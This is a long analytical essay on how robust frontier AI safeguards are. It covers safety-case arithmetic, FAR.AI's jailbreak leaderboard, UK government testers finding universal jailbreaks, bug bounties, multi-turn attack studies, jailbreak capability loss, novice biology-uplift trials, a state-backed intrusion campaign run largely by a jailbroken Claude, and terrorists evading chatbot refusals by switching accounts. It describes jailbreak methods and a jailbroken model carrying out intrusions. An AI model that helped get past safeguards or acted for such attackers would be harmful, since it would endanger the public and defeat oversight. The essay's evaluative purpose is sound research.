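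This approach can give a reasoned answer to how quickly a developer must repair a bypass. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 0.0002 catastrophes a year while the safeguards work and 0.01 a year while a public jailbreak is open, and that the limit is 0.001. If a jailbreak is open for d days in a year, the risk for that year is

0.0002 + (0.01 − 0.0002) × d/365.

This stays below 0.001 if d is less than about 30. A single 18-day repair, like the one for Fable 5, would use up 60% of the year's allowance. If the model became more capable and the risk with an open jailbreak rose to 0.1 a year, the allowance would fall to about three days.

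The argument depends on its assumptions about attackers. If the red team is less skilled than real attackers, the developer will overestimate the effort an attack takes. The developer also has to guess how many people would give up, and there is very little data on would-be bioterrorists. A company that writes and approves its own safety case is also judging its own work. OpenAI's safety reviews may go to its internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation can oversee them. Anthropic requires an outside review of a regular risk report only when the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Its oversight trust can also ask for an outside review.

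A safety case can include the other forms of standard as parts of the argument. A regulator might write, for example:

> Before public release, the developer must show that a team of five specialists with $500,000 and three months would have less than a 5% chance of finding a reusable jailbreak that gives serious help, beyond what other tools provide, towards an attack that could kill more than 1,000 people. The developer must block any such jailbreak within seven days of learning of it.

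This wording settles all six terms, though it limits the chance of a bypass instead of the chance of a catastrophe. Checking it would be expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a team's chance of a bypass is below 5%, a developer would need 59 separate teams to try and all fail, at a cost of nearly $30 million. With a limit of 20%, 14 teams would be enough, for $7 million. The teams would also have to try different ideas, because 59 teams trying the same ones would provide little more evidence than one team. Developers retrain their classifiers whenever a new jailbreak appears, so the result might describe a system that was no longer in use.

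## How robustness is tested and what the tests found

The most direct way to check a rule about specialists would be to pay dozens of specialist teams to attack one model, but that could cost tens of millions of dollars. Testers normally use cheaper methods. They run prepared attacks automatically, give a few skilled people some hours or weeks to get past the model's safeguards, or offer prizes to outsiders. These methods can produce opposite results for the same model. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using an automated test. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that British government testers found universal jailbreaks in every round of their work.

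### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) proposed a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" and tested the flagship models of four leading developers against it. The Standard covers a set of common jailbreaks that anyone can find or easily put together. Under the Standard, developers should use reasonable, up-to-date defences so that none of these jailbreaks reliably gets a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber attacks.

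A model can meet the Standard and still be insecure, but one that fails it is clearly behind the state of the art, because other companies already use publicly described defences that would have prevented the failure. The Standard is much easier to meet than the strict standard, but testers can apply it now, and a single reliable jailbreak is enough to show that a model has failed.

The team prepared 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that would be dangerous no matter who made them. In the other half, the harmful purpose is explicit. Two outside experts reviewed each technical request. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with ordinary industrial work.

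To check that the models normally refused, the team put every goal to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 never gave real help. GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave real help on one goal, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 did on 15.

The team then collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Trying all 1,500 attacks on all 360 goals would have taken 540,000 requests per model, so the team tested in three stages and dropped weak attacks early. It applied the thresholds separately to each model and domain.

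| Stage | Goals tested per domain | Share on which the attack must work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

An attack that passed the last stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak. The early stages probably removed few attacks that would have qualified. If an attack works on 75% of requests, and its results on different requests are independent, it has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

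### Two models held and two did not

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model, so someone who did might have found more. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in several domains, although they mostly exploited the same weak points as the random ones.

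Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500 attacks. Grok improved between versions only in biology, where the expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was no better than Grok 4.3 and sometimes worse.

According to the technical report, random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four flagship models, including Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 did badly in the other four domains, but FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, was misleading when it said that a $58 attack on the model extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested".

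The developers' filters probably explain much of this pattern. When the team sent the biology goals without a jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked nearly all of them before the model started to answer. It blocked none of the cyber goals, and the random attacks found universal jailbreaks there. Fable 5's service blocked every goal in every domain. But blocking requests at the start can't be the only effective defence, because GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked fewer than 3% of the chemical goals at that stage and still withstood the attacks.

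Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of defence to ChatGPT Agent two months later. This is encouraging for developers with weaker safeguards, who can copy methods that already work elsewhere.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so it includes the money spent on failed attacks but not the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone without the toolkit would have to build one or work by hand, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

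An average can also mislead because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten jailbreaks may be minor variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, based on an imagined attacker who tests randomly chosen attacks one at a time. The attacker tries each on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Otherwise, the attacker tests it on more requests, bringing the total to 103. The attacker stops at the first attack that proves reliable.

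The longer test uses 103 requests because an attacker can't tell a reliable jailbreak from a lucky one with a short test. At that length, the attacker has at most about a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works only 75% of the time, and about an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time.

The expected cost is

c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × m × r,

where c is the price of one request, s is the share of attacks that survive the short test, and m is the average number of attacks the attacker must go through to find one that passes both tests. The last term, r, corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful attacks have nothing in common and rises as they share more components.

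Suppose, with invented figures, that a request costs 5 cents, a tenth of attacks pass the short test, one in 50 passes both tests, and r is 2. Each attack then takes 17.5 requests on average, and the total cost is 0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $87.50.

On this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the search found no universal jailbreak. An attacker who skipped the short test would pay much more, up to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini.

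The ranking of the models stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions, but the ranking of the domains is less reliable. According to the launch announcement, cyber was Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at an average of $24 per jailbreak, but in the second estimate cyber is the most expensive to jailbreak of the four domains where Grok failed.

The search found no successes against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the team couldn't calculate a cost directly. They instead assumed the highest success rate that was still statistically plausible, which gave a lower bound of about $14,200. The bound is the same whether or not the attacker uses the short test, even though that test saves a lot of money elsewhere, so it is best treated as a rough floor for this kind of search. It doesn't cover attackers who search in other ways.

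### How much a clean result rules out

If a share p of all possible attacks worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is

(1 − p)^1,000.

If a fraction p of attacks work, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. After 1,000 failed attacks and no successes, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks work. Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

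The limit sounds low, but in a set of 100 million possible attacks it still allows for about 300,000 that work.

| Random attacks, all unsuccessful | Largest plausible share that works | Working attacks this allows among 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |

There may be no attack that works on Fable 5, but random sampling can't show that. An attacker needs only one that works, and hundreds could exist even if a million sampled attacks failed.

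The 500 expert-built attacks provide stronger evidence, although the rule of three doesn't apply to them directly because the expert chose them. Against Grok 4.5, they were about 12 times as likely to be universal as the random ones. If they had the same advantage against Fable 5, the failure of all 500 would suggest that fewer than about 0.05% of random attacks work, or 50,000 in 100 million. This is only a rough guess, because Fable 5's filters may be particularly good at detecting the attacks that experts favour.

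The statistics also depend on the tester recognising successful attacks. FAR.AI used a small language model to judge whether each answer gave real help, addressed the goal and contained enough of the expected harmful details. When the team checked the model's judgments against human labels on 600 answers, the model had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

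That error matters because of the 75% threshold. If the judge missed 23.6% of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score only about 73% and fail to qualify. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 passed in biology, so the miss rate must differ between attacks, but the test probably undercounts universal jailbreaks there.

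Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the ranking of the models. That seems right for the large gap between Grok and Fable 5. But the 600 labelled answers included 200 from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none of those was a real success, so the comparison couldn't measure how often the judge misses a success against a well-defended model.

The test also has an opposite weakness, because the team checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate. Some of the jailbreaks it counted may therefore have produced inaccurate advice.

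The biggest gap is that all the attacks were fixed in advance. The team left out methods that adapt the attack to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. These methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore strong evidence that the models can resist someone working through a list of known tricks, but there is still very little evidence on how they would hold up against a specialist who studies one model for weeks.

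### What skilled testers found

Davies reported in 2025 that, after two years of work, the UK AI Security Institute's team had broken the safeguards of every model it tested, but that the work had become much harder. One model took about ten minutes to break with an attack that was already public. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

The time varied a lot even between requests to the same model. Biological requests that the developer had made a special effort to block took around five hours, while other harmful requests took about ten minutes. This difference helps explain why people on social media can make a model look easy to break soon after its developer has published impressive test results. They may be getting offensive jokes out of it, while the developer tested for help with pathogens. The time also varied between companies, with some of their latest models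 taking half an hour and others five hours.

Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment in safeguards. In a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, a model's capability, measured by a test of scientific knowledge, was a poor predictor of its robustness. Davies reports an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. This result supports FAR.AI's warning in a 2023 essay that robustness wouldn't come automatically as systems improved.

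Hours are a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges, because they depend on the testers' skill and on whether they happen to try a good idea early. They may also understate the progress, since the testers were improving their methods at the same time. But at $200 an hour, seven hours of one expert's time would cost $1,400, far below the $1 million that a strict rule on minimum cost might require.

The institute continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found one for GPT-5.5 that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps. The Decoder also calls the jailbreak universal. Yet GPT-5.5 is one of the models that withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks.

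The main public account of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 9 July. The institute tested the model in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which strengthened the safeguards before the next round. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them.

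The institute had major advantages over an ordinary attacker. Its testers could read the reasoning of the system that monitors the model, knew the exact wording of the rules it enforces, and saw at once how the classifiers rated each attempt. An outsider would probably have taken much longer. However, the speed of the attacks shows that the safeguards depended partly on attackers not knowing how they worked.

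OpenAI tried to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute had reported, and made GPT-5.6 Sol broadly available. The institute expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks. OpenAI says some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and that it wants attackers to need considerable time and effort to find them, which is in effect a graded standard. It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol met that standard at launch, because OpenAI sets no minimum for time or effort and the institute's experts had inside information.

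Four private testing organisations also attacked the model for more than a month before the launch, again with inside information. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found.

### What bug bounties can show

Amazon found a bypass of Fable 5, but it was narrow, judging by the public evidence, so it is compatible with Anthropic's claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak before the model's release. Failing to find a universal jailbreak is no evidence that narrow ones don't exist.

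A bug bounty widens the search by paying outsiders for what they find, but its result depends heavily on who takes part. In Anthropic's public test of February 2025, four of 339 participants got the model to answer all eight questions. If only a random 50 of them had taken part, there would have been about a 53% chance of including none of those four. Anthropic could then have reported that nobody succeeded, even though its classifiers were just as weak.

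Secrecy rules can keep skilled people away from bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely critical reactions on the forum Hacker News to OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5. One commenter said the subject was well within their interests, but that signing a non-disclosure agreement in this area was "a lot to ask". Some bounties run for only a month or two and cover a single product or type of attack. When a developer reports no successful entries, its strict grading may be part of the reason.

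Readers can't easily interpret an announcement that a bounty produced no universal jailbreak unless they know how many people seriously took part, how many hours those participants spent, what information they received, what the prize was and how success was defined. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, criticizes the companies' testing in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the institute's summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, which means their tests were uneven and had "little external input". Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

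Some jailbreakers avoid bounties and publish their findings on X. These findings can be true and important, but a screenshot of one harmful answer doesn't show whether the technique works on other requests or whether the answer is correct. It is better to treat such a jailbreak as unverified until the developer or an independent tester reproduces it. However, a developer's failure to acknowledge a report doesn't show that the report is false.

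### Single messages and longer conversations

Many published benchmarks score a model's reply to a single message. Cisco compared these tests with longer conversations, in which the attacker can respond to a refusal or work towards the harmful request gradually. It tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI (now SpaceXAI), using about 30,000 single messages and 7,000 multi-message attacks.

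| Model | Attack success rate, single message | Attack success rate, several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models | 2.2–3.6% | 11.2–16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks about as robust as the Claude models in the first column and clearly less robust in the second. This strongly supports Cisco's main conclusion that a good score on single messages doesn't show how robust a model is against a persistent user. A regulator would be unwise to rely on single-message tests alone.

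A model's robustness also depends on its settings. When Cisco turned on reasoning for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of the longer attacks fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. A test result may therefore not apply to a customer who uses the same model with different settings. FAR.AI used the highest reasoning level for the models it broke, so they should have been near their most robust.

It is odd that attacks on Nova 2 Lite succeeded less often when the attacker could send several messages, since the attacker could always stop after the first. The two tests must differ in more than the number of messages, perhaps in which requests they contain or how skilfully the attacks are written. If so, we can't attribute the whole rise in the other rows to conversation length.

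Cisco's article promotes a product the company sells to protect AI systems, so Cisco has a commercial interest in concluding that models need outside protection. Its measurements shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but independent testers should repeat them. Many of the attacks also test for harms that are far from catastrophic. Models failed most often on content types that included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A model that fails 20% of these tests might fail a much smaller share of tests about pathogens, where developers have put much more work into safeguards.

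### Why tests of the same model disagree

Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol produced widely different results. OpenAI's own tests included an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. The company also tested the model on a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to jailbreak earlier versions of GPT.

| Test | What the attacker faced | How the attacker worked | Result |
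|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | The model as customers reach it through their own software | Ran 1,500 prepared attacks | No universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | The system with its safeguards, plus inside information about them | Skilled people adapted their attacks | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| OpenAI's automated search | The system with its safeguards | Software searched for new jailbreaks | The best one completed 10% of cyber tasks at first, and none after repairs |
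| OpenAI's fixed prompts | The model without its filters | Sent prompts written to beat earlier models | The model refused 59% of cyber prompts and 5.8% of high-risk biology prompts |

These results don't contradict each other. The refusal rate of 5.8% is very low, but OpenAI measured it with the filters removed, using prompts meant to defeat the model's predecessors. In normal use, a request would also have to get past the filters. The test is useful for measuring one layer of defence, but very misleading as a measure of the whole system.

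FAR.AI and the UK institute both attacked the model with its safeguards in place, and their disagreement is more important. The institute's experts could change an attack as soon as they saw why it had failed, while FAR.AI's attacks didn't change in response to the model. The institute also had inside information and tested long tasks by agents, whereas FAR.AI tested only chat answers. Timing may also have contributed, because FAR.AI ran its attacks after the launch, when OpenAI had already worked to block the jailbreaks the institute had reported.

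Which result should count depends on the attacker a rule is meant to stop. FAR.AI's result is more relevant to an amateur who copies techniques from the internet, and the institute's to a well-funded group of specialists, though such a group would usually lack the institute's inside information. Under the literal strict standard, the institute's result shows that prompts the safeguards should have stopped could trick GPT-5.6 Sol, but not that any one of those prompts could have caused a catastrophe.

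Results also differ by domain. All the jailbreaks the institute reported for GPT-5.6 Sol were for cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests on difficult examples, the monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases but 80.6% of the cyber ones. Harmful and legitimate work are harder to tell apart in cyber than in biology.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI says its newest flagship model is much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives refusal rates for the fixed prompts, again without the filters. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, later the same month.

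| Type of prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Severe biology | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

The comparison favours the new models, because the prompts were written to defeat old ones. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, so Astra can't simply have learned to recognise that attacker's style. The improvement is too large to dismiss. OpenAI cited the cyber figure before the release as evidence of better protection. That figure also means 8.5% of these cyber prompts still got past the model itself, leaving the filters to stop them.

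OpenAI also tested Astra in conversations with attackers that adapt to its answers. The model fails if it gives unsafe help even once in a given number of attempts, so this test is a better measure for the strict standard than an average refusal rate. Astra again did better than earlier models, although this test also covers only the model without its filters.

Prompt injections, which try to hijack a model through outside material, have also become less successful. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against Astra. If attempts were independent, 100 injections against Astra would still have about a 19% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 would have about an 88% chance, so an agent with dangerous permissions would need other protection.

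In tests with the safeguards in place, older cyber jailbreaks no longer led Astra to produce successful exploits. OpenAI did find new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and added defences against them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, tested the biology safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

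Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a jailbreak to unlock forbidden help and leave the model able to do the task well. This is better than the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, where outside testers' findings led to fixes before launch. But the testers may have had less information this time. OpenAI mentions that they were told which safeguards had blocked an attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol's testers could also read the monitor's reasoning.

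OpenAI does not report any jailbreak tests of Astra by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol in every round, so the most informative comparison would be a similar test of Astra, with the same inside information and a published record of the hours spent.

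## Whether a broken safeguard is enough for a catastrophe

British government testers found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing, but an attacker needs more than a jailbreak to cause a catastrophe. The jailbroken model has to give correct answers, the attacker has to be able to act on them, and the action has to do damage on a huge scale. A developer can tolerate some jailbreaks if these later steps usually fail, but if they are easy, the safeguards have to provide nearly all the protection.

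### Whether a jailbroken model is still capable

A jailbroken model may answer a forbidden question and get it wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how often this happens. It is hard to judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so they made models refuse harmless questions about maths and biology, for which they had the right answers. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of the same models without the refusals:

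jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered. If a model is normally right 90% of the time but only 45% when jailbroken, its accuracy has fallen by half, so the jailbreak tax is 50%.

Among the eight jailbreaks, the largest drop in maths accuracy was 92%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused because of its own safety training, the largest drop was 26%. But some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and the size of the drop had no clear link to how often a jailbreak worked. The average drop is therefore a poor guide to the danger, because an attacker who can recognise good answers will choose a jailbreak that barely reduces accuracy.

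Nikolić and colleagues also found that the tax was about the same for larger and smaller versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found that it was smaller for more capable models. Their paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models with five sets of science questions, mainly about biology. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7% (7.1 points).

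Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at that setting was more accurate on every set of questions than Sonnet 4.5 was without a jailbreak. Someone who jailbreaks the newest model may therefore get better answers than an honest user of a slightly older one.

The two studies may disagree because the Claude models are much more capable than any version of Llama 3.1. The jailbreaks also differed. Those that reduced performance most in the older study reworded the request substantially, and a stronger model can't recover information that the rewording loses.

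The strongest jailbreak that Zhu and colleagues tested reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifier, depending on the model. Most of the other jailbreaks no longer worked against the classifier.

Performance still fell more on harder tasks. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12% on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment with an agent, the average loss was 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. A jailbreak may therefore still hamper a long project more than a single answer.

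The low figures for Opus 4.6 may also understate what an attacker would lose. The questions were multiple choice, so a model with no knowledge still gets some right. If accuracy on questions with four options falls from 80% to 60%, the measured loss is 25%, but the part of the score above guessing falls by 36%. The team also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best, which an attacker without the right answers couldn't identify. All the results come from harmless questions and one company's models.

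Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases should not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. Anthropic would have benefited from the opposite result, since any remaining jailbreaks would be less worrying if they greatly reduced the model's capabilities. This makes the conclusion more credible than most of what companies report about their own products.

### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

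Correct answers are dangerous only if they let people do more than they otherwise could. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

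The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what a novice gains once some of the main safeguards have failed.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

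The first row represents four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the models gave no measurable advantage on the trial's main outcome. But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed an advantage. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

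Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with the models got further at 21 of the 22 steps monitored, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large gain. The estimate for the three core tasks together was slightly lower, at 1.32, although gains on separate tasks might be expected to compound over a whole project.

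If ten in 1,000 serious attempts would succeed without AI, a 1.42-fold gain would add about four successes. That is a real increase, but it would be much larger if AI encouraged ten times as many people to try. The trial couldn't measure whether AI would encourage more attempts.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because they couldn't study the tasks outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and 40% of those with AI models never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. A determined person with a year to practise might gain much more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

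### Why newer models might change the result

The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much models from late 2026 would help. That depends partly on why the participants failed. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly, in which case better text would help only a little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

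But the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, reports that wrong advice was frequent, so a lack of practical skill wasn't the only barrier. It also shows that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. If wrong advice caused many of the failures, a repeat of the trial with current models could turn out quite differently. But more accurate advice may not lead to more success in the lab, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer models.

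Tests done on a computer show a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks where that comparison was possible. The 4.16 isn't directly comparable with the 1.42 from the laboratory, because answering a question correctly is only part of making an experiment work. But the gap between the two is still the best available measure of how much protection the laboratory provides.

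The novices also did not use the models to their full ability. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, experts scored 22% and novices with AI help scored 28%, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, Hindustan Times reports. Some of the novices' difficulty may therefore disappear as people get used to the models or as agents take over more of the planning.

Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), doubt that laboratory inexperience was much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the participants without AI models learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers expected. But about 93% of the participants without AI models failed to complete the core tasks, even with the laboratory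 and materials provided. Inexperience stopped most people in the time they had, but a society couldn't rely on it to stop every attacker if there were many.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and comes first. An expert can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and work in a laboratory without attracting attention. Experts are far fewer than novices and can already do much of the work themselves, but a model that solved the one problem holding an expert back would be more dangerous than one that taught a thousand beginners basic laboratory skills.

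An attacker with better advice still needs materials. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A check on an order for dangerous DNA can stop the sale even if a model has told the customer exactly what to buy.

Forecasters seem to think such obstacles matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. These judgements are about a hypothetical result, but they imply that even a large gain in laboratory skill would produce a smaller rise in the final risk.

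### Why a cyber attack needs less from the attacker

In biology, a person still has to carry out what the chatbot describes, whereas an agent can do much of the work of a cyber attack itself.

| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the steps | A person in a laboratory | Often the agent |
| What the attacker needs besides the model | Materials, equipment and practice | A computer and a way to reach the target |
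| When a mistake becomes apparent | Often after days or weeks | Often within seconds |
| What can still prevent the harm | Controls on materials, failed experiments | The target's defences and repairs |

Fast feedback also makes the jailbreak tax less of an obstacle. A novice in a laboratory may follow a wrong instruction for a week without noticing, but an agent whose attack fails can detect the failure at once and try another.

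In November 2025, Anthropic described an early case in which a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state got past Claude's safeguards and used it against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work. Anthropic closed the accounts after its monitoring picked up the activity, but by then the group had broken into a small number of the organisations.

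The account comes from the company that sells the model, and outsiders can't check the estimate of how much work the AI did. If the estimate is roughly right, the attackers turned a jailbreak into real intrusions without performing most of the steps themselves. No one has reported anything comparable in biology.

The result was espionage, though, not a catastrophe. The group failed against most of its targets, and shutting down a power grid takes much more than breaking into an office network. An attacker would also have to get into the control systems and defeat the equipment and staff that keep the grid stable. But this campaign used a 2025 model, and a comparable group with a jailbroken model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would probably succeed against more of its targets.

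Ordinary criminals seem to have gained less from AI. Researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde examined 97,895 threads from underground forums, according to a summary in Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime*. The criminals used AI mostly for schemes that need little skill, such as spam and romance scams. Most jailbreaks stopped working soon after they appeared, and AI services marketed to criminals rarely produced working malware. This suggests that safeguards hold back people who depend on jailbreaks shared by others, as most people do. The study is much weaker evidence about state-backed groups, which have no reason to discuss their methods on a forum.

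### How Boko Haram used chatbots

The most detailed evidence of terrorists getting past safeguards comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgency in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both main factions had used the leading American chatbots and China's DeepSeek to plan attacks, maintain weapons and improve explosives. The former members credited AI with more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense.

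The chatbots sometimes refused, but the former members said this was manageable. Trainers linked to Islamic State taught selected commanders how to get around the restrictions, and users changed accounts when a company blocked one. The factions also set up teams of five to 20 people to question the models for the fighters, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Greenblatt's plan for catching misusers relies heavily on permanent bans. An organisation with outside helpers who supply accounts is much harder to ban than one person, because identity checks would have to stop the helpers too.

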